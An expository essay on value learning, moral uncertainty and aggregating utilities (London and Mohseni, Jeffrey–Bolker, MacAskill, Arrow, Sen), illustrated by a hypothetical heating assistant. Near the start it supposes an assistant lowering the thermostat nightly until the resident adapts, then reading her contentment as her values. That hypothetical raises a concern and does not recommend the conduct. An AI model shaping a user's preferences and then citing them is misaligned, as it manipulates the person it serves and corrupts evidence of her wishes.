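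On this view, a value-learning map needs a model of how values produce feelings and a rule for discarding faulty feelings. That rule is a normative assumption. A heating assistant would also need a choice model, because it observes the resident's behaviour, not her feelings. It should also be careful about inferring her values from feelings it has caused. If it lowered the thermostat by a tenth of a degree each night until she got used to 17 degrees, her contentment in March would be poor evidence of what she valued in November.

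### Thinking before choosing

Cyert and DeGroot's adaptive utility also assumes an unknown quantity that experience reveals. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, consider people who have not yet thought about their options in enough detail. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange, and each thinks they can only divide it or fight over it. After talking, they realise that they could divide it in several ways. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have the part they want.

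London and Mohseni set out to match a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, which says that free evidence never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. The reason is that

Σ P(e) · max E[u | a, e] ≥ max Σ P(e) · E[u | a, e],

where the sums run over the possible pieces of evidence e and each maximum is over the actions a. On the left, the agent picks the best action for each piece of evidence. On the right, it picks one action for all of them, which it could also have done on the left.

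The theorem assumes that the agent expects to follow through on its plans, that its actions don't affect the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, and that its prior is mathematically well behaved. It can also fail when other people react to what the agent learns. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover a boiler once the owner has had the chance to test it, which would leave her worse off than if she couldn't test it.

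London and Mohseni's counterpart concerns an option A that the agent currently thinks is best. To refine A, she notices two ways of carrying it out, B₁ and B₂, which she had not distinguished before. She doesn't yet know what utilities u₁ and u₂ she will give them, or the probability q that doing A would have meant doing B₁. Her present valuation must satisfy what the paper calls the refinement reflection principle,

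U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂],

so that she does not expect A to look better or worse on average after she has thought about it. She must also think it possible that u₁ and u₂ differ. The theorem says that the expected utility of her best option after refining is then strictly higher than before.

Suppose the resident values turning the heating on tonight at 0.6 and leaving it off at 0.5. She then realises she could heat only the living room or only the bedroom. She expects one to be worth 0.9 and the other 0.3, but she can't tell which is which without more thought, and would otherwise be equally likely to heat either. Turning the heating on is still worth 0.6 on average, but if she thinks first, she can choose the room worth 0.9. The proof generalises this example, using the fact that the larger of two different numbers is always greater than any average that gives weight to both.

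This only works if she can choose between the two versions. "Press the button and the boiler works" is better than "press the button and the boiler fails", but noticing the difference gives her no new option. Philosophers also disagree about q, a probability she assigns to her own action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* report that Isaac Levi thought such probabilities made no sense, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz have argued that deliberation often needs them.

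The theorem doesn't settle whether reflection discovers values or creates them. The resident would gain just as much if she had always had a complete utility function and were only now working out part of it. London and Mohseni in fact start from an ideal agent who has evaluated every possible distinction, and they describe an ordinary agent's utilities as a coarse part of the ideal agent's.

### Does present value equal expected later value?

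The reflection principle makes sense when thinking corrects mistakes. If the resident expects the heating to seem less worthwhile once she has thought about the bill, she should lower her valuation now. But if she expects to grow fond of 17 degrees after a month of it, that gives her no reason to value it more tonight. London and Mohseni set such cases aside, saying they model how people specify commitments they already have, not experiences that transform preferences. So she can apply the principle only if she already knows whether she is about to discover her values or change them.

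Without the principle, the theorem can fail. Suppose she values heating at 0.6 now, but expects that after reflection the better room will be worth 0.4 and the other 0. She would then leave the heating off, for 0.5. By the theorem's measure, thinking has cost her 0.1, even if her later judgement is wiser. (Comparing the 0.5 with the earlier 0.6 also assumes that her old and new utilities share a scale.)

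The way she reflects matters too. If she expects to value heating at 0.8 after thinking about it in bed and at 0.4 after thinking about it at her desk, her present valuation can't equal both. For the principle to hold however she reflects, every way of reflecting must have the same expected result, which resembles the condition for an unriggable map. Sotala gives a reason to doubt that people meet this condition. When someone resolves a moral dilemma, the intuitions on the losing side may weaken, so the order in which they consider several dilemmas could determine the values they end up with.

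Thinking also takes time. London and Mohseni show that if each round of thinking loses the agent the same amount through delay, and later rounds gain less, the agent should continue until the next round would gain less than the delay loses. If each delay loses 0.05 and successive rounds gain 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02, the agent should think for two rounds and then act.

Sometimes thinking removes a conflict between values. A resident who wants both a warm house and a low heating bill may not know how many pounds a degree is worth. If she realises that she could leave the heating off and spend the evening at her sister's warm flat, that may be best for both warmth and the bill, and she no longer needs to put a price on warmth. London and Mohseni prove only that such an option has some chance of turning up, provided that the person's uncertainty allows for it.

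They also claim that when two people bargain, both gain on average from refining what they are bargaining over. They use John Nash's model, in which people settle on the agreement with the highest product of their gains over having no agreement. In an idealised version of the orange example, each person's payoff doubles from 0.5 to 1. But they assume in the proof that neither person can lose when more agreements become possible, which is not always true in Nash's model. Suppose the best agreement so far gives two people 0.75 each, and a new one would give the first person 1 and the second 0.7. The product rises from about 0.56 to 0.7, so they switch and the second person loses 0.05. The claim may still be true of the games in the paper, but it needs a different proof.

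If people's values start out coarse, an assistant should not read too much into their first answers. When a resident says she wants the heating on, the assistant should treat her answer as a rough average of how she values several ways of heating the house. It may do better to describe those ways than to repeat the question. The designers must also decide which kinds of reflection count as evidence of what people value.

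### Desirability without complete worlds

London and Mohseni work in a framework that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. It assigns both a probability P and a desirability U to propositions, such as "the heating is on tonight". Actions are propositions too. The main requirement is that the desirability of a proposition E is the average over the ways it could be true. For any other proposition A,

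U(E) = [P(E and A)·U(E and A) + P(E and not A)·U(E and not A)] / P(E).

If having the heating on is worth 1 when a guest comes and 0.6 otherwise, and a guest comes one time in four, then the desirability of "the heating is on" is the weighted average, 0.7. In Bolker's mathematics, every proposition can be divided further, so no proposition describes a complete world. The agent has only these averages, and they need not come from a utility function over complete worlds.

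Abram Demski defends this approach in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He argues against a view he calls reductive utility, in which a utility function computes a number from a complete physical description of the universe. Under that view, the resident's utility function would have to recognise a comfortable house from the positions of its particles, although she can judge comfort without knowing any physics. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have such a function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

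Demski's other objection concerns computation. Suppose servicing the boiler is worth 10 on whatever day it happens, and never servicing it is worth −10. No program can always compute the utility of a complete history, because however many days have passed without a service, one might still come. *Value Under Ignorance* excludes such functions by requiring continuity. Demski would keep them, because an agent can still calculate its expected utility without knowing how the history ends. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 1/4 to a service on the first day, 1/8 to the second and so on, leaving 1/2 for never. Its expected utility starts at 0, then falls to about −3.3 after one day without a service and −6 after two.

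The researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that an agent's concepts may change as it learns, but thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offers at most a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how observations change their desirability, then prove that the resulting agent behaves well. She also thinks we can keep utility functions. The resident's function can be about comfort, in whatever terms she understands it, while learning physics can give her a more detailed model of how comfortable houses work. Kosoy has developed a theory along these lines, although it replaces ordinary expected values with a more general kind and has other limitations.

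Kosoy also doubts that we need utility functions that no program can compute, since there may be no best policy for them. Switching to expectations doesn't always help. Suppose somebody picks a computer program at random, and the boiler gets its service on day n if the program stops after n steps. An agent can calculate the probability of a service on any particular day, but the probability that a service ever happens is the probability that a random program eventually stops, which no program can compute exactly.

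Demski replied that he wants to allow as many coherent preferences as possible, to avoid ruling out some that people have. An agent without a best policy could aim to limit its losses instead. He also thinks people may never finish reconciling the different sets of concepts in which they express their values, such as those of an economist and a hippie. Kosoy would model this as preferences that change over time, and let the machine learn how they change. Like the critic and the defenders of hidden values, they disagree about whether to treat a person's later values as an improved version of her earlier ones or as new.

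Inferring desirabilities from preferences is also harder in this framework because the preferences don't determine a unique probability function, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Suppose the resident thinks the boiler is equally likely to work or fail tonight, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. We could instead assign working a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 2/3, and failing a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of −2. The average is still 0, and we can adjust every other proposition in a similar way without changing any of her preferences. We therefore cannot tell from her preferences alone whether she thinks failure is unlikely but dreads it, or thinks it is more likely and minds it less.

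A rational agent also doesn't need a preference between every two propositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey and require only that the gaps in her preferences can be filled without violating the other conditions of rationality. There may be many ways to fill them, and nothing described so far makes any one of the results her actual set of preferences.

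A value-learning map of this kind would take an interaction history and return a desirability for each proposition the assistant can consider, including "ask her first and do what she says". It would not assign probabilities to complete utility functions, so it avoids assuming that she has one. But the designers still have to specify what a press of the "warmer" button is evidence of.

### Values that explain other values

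Sotala illustrates the problem of changing concepts with American law, which used to hold that landowners controlled everything above their land to an unlimited height. When aeroplanes arrived, it was unclear whether pilots needed permission from everyone whose land they flew over. Congress made the air a public highway, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld this. Knowing how much people valued owning land would not have settled the question, because we would also have needed to know why they valued it. Sotala suggests that the new rule made sense because it did landowners little harm and made air travel possible.

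He has other objections to treating values as a utility function. In one experiment, children pointed to one of two trays of sweets and received the other. Many three-year-olds pointed to the tray with five sweets and received two, even though they understood the rule. An assistant that inferred their preferences from these choices would conclude that they wanted fewer sweets. Wanting and liking also involve different brain processes, which a utility function fitted to choices does not distinguish.

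Sotala proposes that values are concepts to which a person has attached positive or negative feelings because such situations rewarded her in the past. If the original reward stops, some of these concepts keep their appeal and others lose it. A value learner could map a person's concepts and feelings and use them to predict how she would judge something new. Sotala admits that his theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that it does not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires.

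*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* gives a formula for how one value can explain another. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is its value for its own sake, and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that it affects. Impact(o, x) is the expected value from x, or from its absence, if o happens, minus the same quantity if o does not happen.

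Suppose the resident runs the heating overnight only to protect the pipes. A burst pipe is worth −10 to her, and its probability is 0.01 with the heating on and 0.11 with it off. The heating is therefore worth −0.1 − (−1.1) = 1. If she insulates the pipes, so that the probability is 0.01 either way, the heating is worth 0. An assistant that had learned only "overnight heating is worth 1" would keep running it, while one that had learned why she runs it would stop.

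*Machine Theory of Mind* concludes that utility functions lose this information. That is true of a function that assigns a number directly to overnight heating, but less true of one over more detailed outcomes, because an assistant that knows how bad and how likely a burst pipe is can calculate the value of heating. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework allows the same calculation. But neither approach records which things the resident values for their own sake, and her present valuations don't reveal this, since overnight heating could also be worth 1 to her if she simply liked a warm hall at night. To tell the difference, the assistant could ask her or see what she does once the pipes are insulated.

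A map based on this account would assign probabilities to whole structures of values and beliefs, so the assistant would have to infer far more from the same behaviour.

The assistant would also have to decide what to do about false beliefs. If the resident heats the house overnight because she wrongly thinks that pipes freeze at 5 degrees, the structure shows that the belief is the problem, but not whether the assistant should do what she wants now or what she would want if she knew the truth. *Machine Theory of Mind* leaves this question open, using the example of someone who values smoking only because he thinks it is harmless.

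## Weighing rival hypotheses about one's own utility

An assistant that cannot tell whether to follow the resident's present wishes or better-informed ones could keep both as candidates and average them, as Dewey's formula does. But this means adding numbers from different utility functions.

Suppose the assistant must choose between a warm setting and a cool one. It gives a probability of 0.6 to a "warmth" function, which assigns 1 to the warm setting and 0 to the cool one, and a probability of 0.4 to a "thrift" function, which does the reverse. The warm setting has an expected utility of 0.6 and the cool one 0.4, so the assistant chooses warm. Doubling the thrift function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it raises the cool setting's expected utility to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the assistant chooses cool.

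### The exchange rate in the pool

If we multiply the thrift function by k, the assistant chooses the warm setting only when the probability of the warmth function is above k/(1 + k). That threshold is 1/2 when k is 1 and about 0.999 when k is 1,000. Whoever writes down the candidate functions therefore sets an exchange rate between them, even if they give every function a maximum of 1.

Evidence about which candidate is true changes the probabilities but not the threshold. We cannot infer k from the resident's behaviour either, because larger utilities affect her choices in the same way as greater consistency, b. If the designers fix b at 1 for both the thrift function and its doubled version, the data can favour one over the other, but the exchange rate then comes from the assumption about b.

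The exchange rate stops mattering once the assistant has enough evidence for one candidate. Until then, the rate affects how the assistant runs the house and how much effort it puts into learning. At the original probabilities, a perfectly reliable answer from the resident would raise expected utility by 0.4 if k is 1, by 0.6 if k is 2, and by 0.04 if k is 0.1.

Adding a constant to one candidate utility function usually doesn't change the agent's choice, because it raises the expected utility of every option equally. But if the agent can influence which candidate it ends up believing, the constant can raise some options more than others. The child who chose which parent to ask preferred the mother because a banker's life scored 10 and a doctor's scored 1. If we add 20 to every value of the doctor's function, the child will ask the father instead. With a riggable map, the choice can depend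 on the arbitrary zero as well as the arbitrary unit.

### When the unit is already fixed

The problem does not arise when the assistant is unsure whether the house is draughty, because the same utility function applies either way. It also does not arise when the hypotheses are rival estimates of a quantity measured in a fixed unit. Suppose one more degree tonight costs £1, and the assistant thinks that a degree is worth £1.50 to the resident with probability 0.6 and £0.40 with probability 0.4. Turning up the heating either gains her 50p or loses her 60p, for an average gain of 6p. We cannot double the second utility function alone, because a pound would then matter twice as much under it, and a pound is worth the same under both hypotheses.

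But that agreement is an extra assumption. Suppose we measure everything in degrees instead. Under the first hypothesis, £1 is worth two thirds of a degree, so turning up the heating gains a third of a degree. Under the second, £1 is worth 2.5 degrees, so turning up the heating loses 1.5 degrees. With the same preferences and probabilities as before, the average is now a loss of 0.4 degrees, and the assistant should leave the heating alone.

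The right unit depends on why the assistant is unsure. If it doesn't know how much she feels the cold, a pound may well matter the same to her under each hypothesis, and it should calculate in pounds. If it knows how cold she feels but not whether she is short of money, the degree is the better unit. She could be willing to pay the same amount for a degree in both cases, so the assistant can't choose the unit from her preferences alone.

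### Comparing moral theories

Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask what someone should do if she is unsure which moral theory is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call the strength of a theory's reasons for an option its "choiceworthiness". When gains in choiceworthiness are comparable across theories, they recommend the option with the highest value of

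EC(A) = C₁·CW₁(A) + C₂·CW₂(A) + …

where Cᵢ is the person's probability for theory i and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to that theory.

Their main argument is that moral uncertainty deserves the same treatment as uncertainty about facts. A woman might think it is wrong to eat any animal that counts as a person, but be unsure whether chickens do. She might also be unable to tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what it takes to be a person. It would be odd if she had to settle that before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

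They also argue that she should sometimes choose an option that isn't best under any theory. Suppose she doesn't know whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One option is permissible if their welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, another is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong in both cases. The third seems the sensible choice even though she is certain it is wrong.

A lukewarm setting might play this role for the heating assistant. If it is worth 0.7 under both the warmth function and the original thrift function, its expected utility is 0.7, which is higher than that of either extreme. It remains the best option for any k between about 0.64 and 3.5. A good compromise therefore lets the assistant tolerate a fairly large error in the exchange rate.

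Sceptics deny that we can compare theories in this way. They argue that each theory's unit is arbitrary, as it is for any utility function derived from preferences over lotteries, and that even natural-looking comparisons have absurd results. The philosopher Brian Hedden considers someone who is unsure whether to maximise total or average happiness, and who values a unit of total happiness the same as a unit of average happiness. A policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. She must support it unless she is more than 99.99999999% sure that she should maximise the average.

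MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are obvious. If two versions of utilitarianism agree about human welfare and differ only on whether animals count, saving a human life should have the same value under both. This is like assuming that a pound has the same value to the resident under both hypotheses about how much she feels the cold.

A third theory can sometimes provide a way to compare two that have nothing in common. Someone might be unsure whether only pleasure matters, only achievement matters, or both do, but be certain how to weigh them if both do. MacAskill and colleagues think she can reasonably use that weighing to compare the first two theories. Similarly, a candidate on which the resident values each degree of warmth at £1.50 would supply an exchange rate between "only warmth matters" and "only money matters". But if the pool also contains a candidate on which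 he values each degree at £0.40, the two exchange rates conflict.

They answer the arbitrary-unit argument by denying that a theory is only a ranking of options. Suppose Sophie used to think that her family's welfare mattered more than that of strangers, and now thinks that everyone's matters equally. She might have concluded that her family matters less than she thought, or that strangers matter more. Both views rank every option the same way, but more is at stake on the second. If they are right, doubling a utility function can produce a different hypothesis rather than the same one in new units. A heating assistant whose candidates contain only preferences could not represent this difference unless its designers added an account of why things matter to the resident.

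Where no comparison between theories is available, MacAskill and colleagues rescale the theories so that each has the same spread of values. This is one of several normalisation rules.

### Following the most probable hypothesis

We could avoid comparisons by acting on whichever hypothesis is most probable. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) defends this approach to moral theories. They argue that it produces consistent choices over time, while its main rivals either need a non-arbitrary way to compare theories or are open to a moral version of a money pump, a series of individually acceptable trades that leaves someone worse off. An assistant following this rule would choose the warm setting in the opening example whatever the value of k.

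But its choice depends on how we count hypotheses. Suppose we split the warmth function into two versions, each with a probability of 0.3, that differ only in how they rate temperatures when guests stay. The thrift function, at 0.4, is now the most probable, so the assistant chooses the cool setting. It does so even on a night without guests, when it is 60% sure that the warm setting is right.

Gustafsson and Torpman propose counting two theories as one if the person is certain never to face a situation in which they recommend different things. MacAskill and colleagues object that this leaves far too many theories. Someone might assign 1% probability to each of 98 slightly different versions of one view and 2% to a rival. She would then have to follow the rival, even when what it recommends is wrong according to all 98 versions. The difficulty is worse for the heating assistant. If a degree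 could be worth any amount of money to the resident, each exact amount may have a probability of zero, so that no amount is the most probable.

Choosing the option most likely to be right would avoid the counting problem, since the warm setting has a 0.6 probability of being right however we divide the hypotheses. But neither rule would choose the lukewarm setting, because it is not the best option under either function.

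Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues against the rule he had defended, because in some cases it recommends a sequence of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices. An assistant whose beliefs change could have a similar problem. Suppose that in November, when the warmth function is the favourite, the assistant makes a change that gains 1 under that function and loses 3 under the thrift function. By December the thrift function is the favourite, and the assistant makes another change that gains 1 under thrift and loses 3 under warmth. Together the changes score −2 under each function, while making neither would have scored 0, so we can tell that the result is worse under both functions without comparing their scales.

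### Letting the hypotheses bargain

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate and then vote. They believe each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, which gives even a majority a reason to compromise. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so an unpopular one cannot win by luck.

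In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% probability to the view that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, which is few delegates' first choice but which none strongly opposes.

For the heating assistant, a parliament of 100 would have 60 delegates for warmth and 40 for thrift. If the only options are warm and cool, warm wins. If lukewarm is available, both groups value it at 0.7. The warmth delegates expect 0.6 from a lottery between warm and cool, and the thrift delegates expect 0.4, so both gain by agreeing on lukewarm. Doubling the thrift function doesn't change the result, because each group uses only its own scale. Splitting a hypothesis into several versions that agree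 about tonight doesn't change it either.

Newberry and Ord claim that some parliaments could accept compromises that maximising expected choiceworthiness would reject at any exchange rate. A lukewarm setting worth 0.45 under each function would be such a compromise, but the warmth delegates would refuse it because they expect 0.6 without an agreement. Any such compromise is worse than the lottery for at least one group, so delegates who maximise expected utility would never all accept it. The claim therefore requires delegates who reason in some other way.

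A theory's number of delegates depends only on its probability, so it cannot dominate the parliament by assigning enormous numbers to everything. This is useful if the numbers are large only because someone chose a small unit. But suppose there is a 1% chance that the resident has an illness that makes cold nights dangerous. A single delegate representing that possibility might secure the heating on those nights by trading away its votes on everything else, but only if the same session covers enough other decisions.

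Separate sessions can also produce inconsistent choices. With three equally probable hypotheses, two thirds of the delegates might prefer warm to lukewarm, two thirds lukewarm to cool, and two thirds cool to warm. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a series of such votes can be worse than another available series. A single session covering every future decision would solve this but would be far too complicated to carry out.

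### Agents that vote

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) tested two voting systems on simple grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes at another person's expense. Their agents gave fixed probabilities to a utilitarian theory, which counts all harm, and a deontological theory, which counts only harm the agent causes. Adding the theories' values directly would give too much weight to whichever theory used larger numbers, so Ecoffet and Lehman wanted each theory's influence to depend on its probability and not on its scale.

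In the first system, Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory. All the learners start with the same budget of votes, which they spend for or against actions during the episode. The system weights the votes by the theories' probabilities and takes the action with the highest total. In a single trolley problem, each learner spent its whole budget on its preferred action, so the system always followed the more probable theory, however many people were on the track. When the agent faced two problems in a row and didn't know how serious the second would be, the learners sometimes saved votes, and the stakes began to affect which action the system took.

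In another test, the agent could push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, divert it towards two people as a compromise, or do nothing and let it hit X people.

| Theory | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Nash voting almost never chose to divert the trolley, even when the two theories were nearly equally probable. A heating assistant that used Nash voting for a single evening would likewise not choose the lukewarm setting. Over a winter, though, its warmth learner might save votes for the coldest nights.

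The second system, variance voting, replaces strategic votes with each theory's actual values, rescaled to have the same average spread over the situations the agent encounters. It responded to the stakes and often chose the compromise, but its choices could also change when an option was added that was never best under either theory. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one, the agent did nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. The new action increased the spread of the utilitarian values more, so rescaling shrank the differences between the utilitarian values of the remaining options. Similarly, adding a button that shuts down the boiler for the winter could weaken the warmth function's influence on an ordinary evening, even if the assistant would never press it.

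Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest inferring a common scale from what people consider appropriate under moral uncertainty. Suppose the resident is two thirds sure that she cares more about warmth than money, and finds the warm and cool settings equally appropriate. If she weighs the two functions by their probabilities, k must be 2. This gives the assistant evidence about the exchange rate, but only if she reasons this way and knows her own probabilities.

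### Objectives that leave some comparisons open

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a single objective that ranks every outcome. He relies on results about populations of different sizes, mainly from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, rather than on Arrow's theorem about voting.

In one of these results, we start with a population A whose members are all equally and extremely happy. It seems no worse to make them all slightly happier and add many people whose lives are barely worth living. If we add enough people, it seems at least as good to give everyone the same low level of welfare, slightly above that of the added people. It is better to raise everyone a little further, to a level still very low. The final population is therefore better than A. But it also seems that some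 extremely happy population is at least as good as any population with very low welfare, and A could be that population. No complete ranking satisfies all four judgements.

Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other goals. Suppose the resident wants to save money and cannot feel a difference of one degree, so she judges 20 degrees better than 21, 19 better than 20, and 18 better than 19. But she can feel a difference of three degrees and judges 21 better than 18. Any utility function the assistant learned from her choices would contradict at least one of these four judgements. Letting several theories vote would not avoid this if the result is still a complete ranking.

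He proposes objectives that leave some comparisons open. One type allows the assistant to treat two options as incomparable. The assistant must then leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because accepting any three would contradict the fourth. The other type assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the probabilities of violating each one add up to at least 1, and at least one is 1/4 or more.

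The theorems show that any utility function must violate one of the principles, not that a utility function is impossible. Uncertainty about the ranking doesn't by itself avoid this violation. If the assistant gives each possible ranking a utility function and averages the functions, the result is still a complete ranking, and it again depends on the exchange rates between the functions.

One of Eckersley's decision rules does not use the average. The assistant takes the option most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the next option's by a set margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. With a margin of 0.3 and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it would ask the resident, whether or not we double the thrift function. But the rule does not account for how much is at stake. If the cool setting has a 95% chance of being best, the assistant will choose it without asking, even if the other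 5% is the chance that the resident has an illness that makes a cold night dangerous.

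## Adding up the utilities of different people

Suppose the resident, Anna, now shares the house with Ben. Anna wants it warm, Ben wants to save money, and the assistant has learned both their utility functions. It still needs to know how a gain for Anna compares with a loss for Ben. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could settle such comparisons.

### Robbins's objection

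Robbins (1932) criticised a common argument for redistributing income. The argument was that an extra pound matters less to a person the more she already has, so taking a pound from someone rich and giving it to someone poor should increase total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that one person's uses for her own money can be ranked. But the conclusion also requires comparing her satisfaction with somebody else's, and he thought that step was unsupported.

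If we disagree about whether a man prefers one good to another, we can ask him or watch what he buys. But if we disagree about how his satisfaction from £1,000 a year compares with another man's from £2,000, asking won't help, because each may claim to be the more satisfied. Neither can look into the other's mind, and a blood test wouldn't measure their satisfaction. Robbins therefore called such comparisons "essentially normative". If a visitor told us that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction as other people from the same income, we could call the claim hateful, but we could not refute it. In terms of utility functions, the visitor has multiplied his caste's utilities by ten, which changes none of their preferences.

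Robbins did not want people to stop comparing the satisfaction of different people. He thought it convenient to assume, when setting taxes, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, and he believed that modern societies which assumed anything else would be unstable. In a 1938 comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he described the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod as very slender.

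*Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) connects the economics of this period with the logical positivists, philosophers who held that only statements we can verify by observation have meaning. Paul Samuelson wrote similarly in 1947 that an assumption which places no restriction on the data is meaningless. Robbins's argument needs only a weaker claim, since he treated comparisons between people as value judgements rather than as meaningless. The heating assistant therefore needs a normative assumption to compare Anna with Ben, just as it did to tell Anna's mistakes from her wishes.

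### Arrow's theorem

We might hope to avoid comparisons by using only each person's ranking of the options. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is impossible if we want a rule that meets some modest conditions. The rule takes everyone's rankings and produces a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists five conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
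- Ordering: the group's ranking is always complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

With at least two people and at least three options, no rule satisfies all five.

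Majority voting fails the ordering condition because three voters can produce a cycle, as the three equally probable hypotheses did in the moral parliament. Awarding points for rank fails independence. Suppose each person gives 2 points to their favourite setting, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Anna ranks warm above lukewarm above cool, and Ben ranks cool above warm above lukewarm, so warm beats cool by 3 points to 2. If Anna moves lukewarm to the bottom of her list and Ben moves it above warm, cool wins by 3 points to 2, although neither has changed their mind about whether warm is better than cool.

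The proof of Arrow's theorem is short for two people. Suppose Anna prefers warm to cool, Ben prefers cool to warm, and the group ranking puts warm above cool. By independence, it does so whenever they disagree this way about the two settings, wherever they place lukewarm. Universal domain allows any rankings, so suppose Anna ranks warm above cool and cool above lukewarm, while Ben ranks cool above both of the others. The group ranking puts warm above cool by independence, and cool above lukewarm because both residents do. By transitivity, it puts warm above lukewarm.

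We have not specified how Ben ranks warm against lukewarm, so by independence, Anna's preference for warm over lukewarm must prevail whatever he thinks. A similar argument extends her power to every other pair of settings, which makes her a dictator. If the rule had sided with Ben at the start, he would have become the dictator. Calling warm and cool equally good would not help, because cool would still rank above lukewarm. Warm would then also rank above lukewarm, even if Ben objected.

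Arrow's theorem does not show that every rule usually works badly, and we can avoid it by restricting the rankings people may have. Suppose three people share the house, and each has a favourite temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it. Majority voting then never produces a cycle, and the middle of the three favourites beats every alternative. But the vote doesn't measure how strongly each person feels. If two people slightly prefer 17 degrees to 20 and the third is miserable at 17, they still get 17. An assistant that has learned cardinal utilities seems to have this missing information.

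### Why cardinal utilities are not enough

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to rules that take everyone's utility function instead of everyone's ranking. The independence condition then says that if each person gives x and y the same utilities in two situations, the group must rank x and y the same way in both. Since the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, Sen also considered requiring the group's ranking to stay the same if we apply a different positive affine transformation to each person's utilities. He proved that no rule can meet this requirement along with the other conditions.

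Suppose Anna's utilities are 10 for warm and 2 for cool, while Ben's are 0.2 and 0.3. Anna appears to have far more at stake. But if we multiply her utilities by 0.0125 and add 0.175, they become 0.3 and 0.2. If we multiply Ben's by 80 and subtract 14, they become 2 and 10. Ben now appears to be the one with far more at stake, although neither person's preferences have changed.

We can always do this. Suppose a person gives x the higher utility of two options x and y, and we want to replace her utilities u(x) and u(y) by any other numbers p and q, with p greater than q. We multiply by

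a = (p − q) / (u(x) − u(y))

and add b = q − a·u(y). By independence, these two numbers are all that the rule can use from each person when it ranks x and y. Since we may replace them with any other pair in the same order, the only information left is the order. The rule must therefore work from rankings alone, and Arrow's theorem applies.

A third option gives more information, because the ratios between one person's gains are the same on every scale. But independence prevents a rule from using Anna's view of lukewarm when it ranks warm against cool. The assistant can avoid Sen's result by giving up independence, as normalisation rules do when they set each person's scale by her best and worst options. Or it can keep independence and assume that some comparisons between people are meaningful.

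### What each kind of comparison allows

There are several such assumptions, and each corresponds to a set of changes that we can make to everybody's utilities without losing any information.

| Assumption | Changes that lose no information | What we can compare across people |
|---|---|---|
| No comparability | Multiply each person's utilities by her own positive number and add her own constant | Nothing |
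| Unit comparability | Multiply everyone's by the same positive number and add a different constant for each person | Gains and losses |
| Level comparability | Apply the same increasing function to everyone's | Who is better off |
| Both | Multiply everyone's by the same positive number and add the same constant | Gains, losses and who is better off |

Suppose the warm setting gives Anna a utility of 5 and Ben 1, while the cool setting gives her 3 and him 2. The warm setting has the higher sum, 6 to 5. The cool setting is better for the worse-off person, who is Ben in both cases.

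With unit comparability alone, we may add 10 to both of Ben's utilities, making them 11 and 12. The warm setting still has the higher sum, because Anna's gain of 2 exceeds Ben's loss of 1. But Anna is now worse off than Ben, and she does better with the warm setting, so giving priority to the worst off now favors that setting. Unit comparability is therefore enough for comparing sums but not for giving priority to the worst off.

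Level comparability alone lets us replace every utility u by −1/u, because this keeps all these numbers in the same order. Ben is still the worse-off person, and he still does better with the cool setting. But the sum is now −1.2 for warm and about −0.83 for cool, so the cool setting now has the higher sum.

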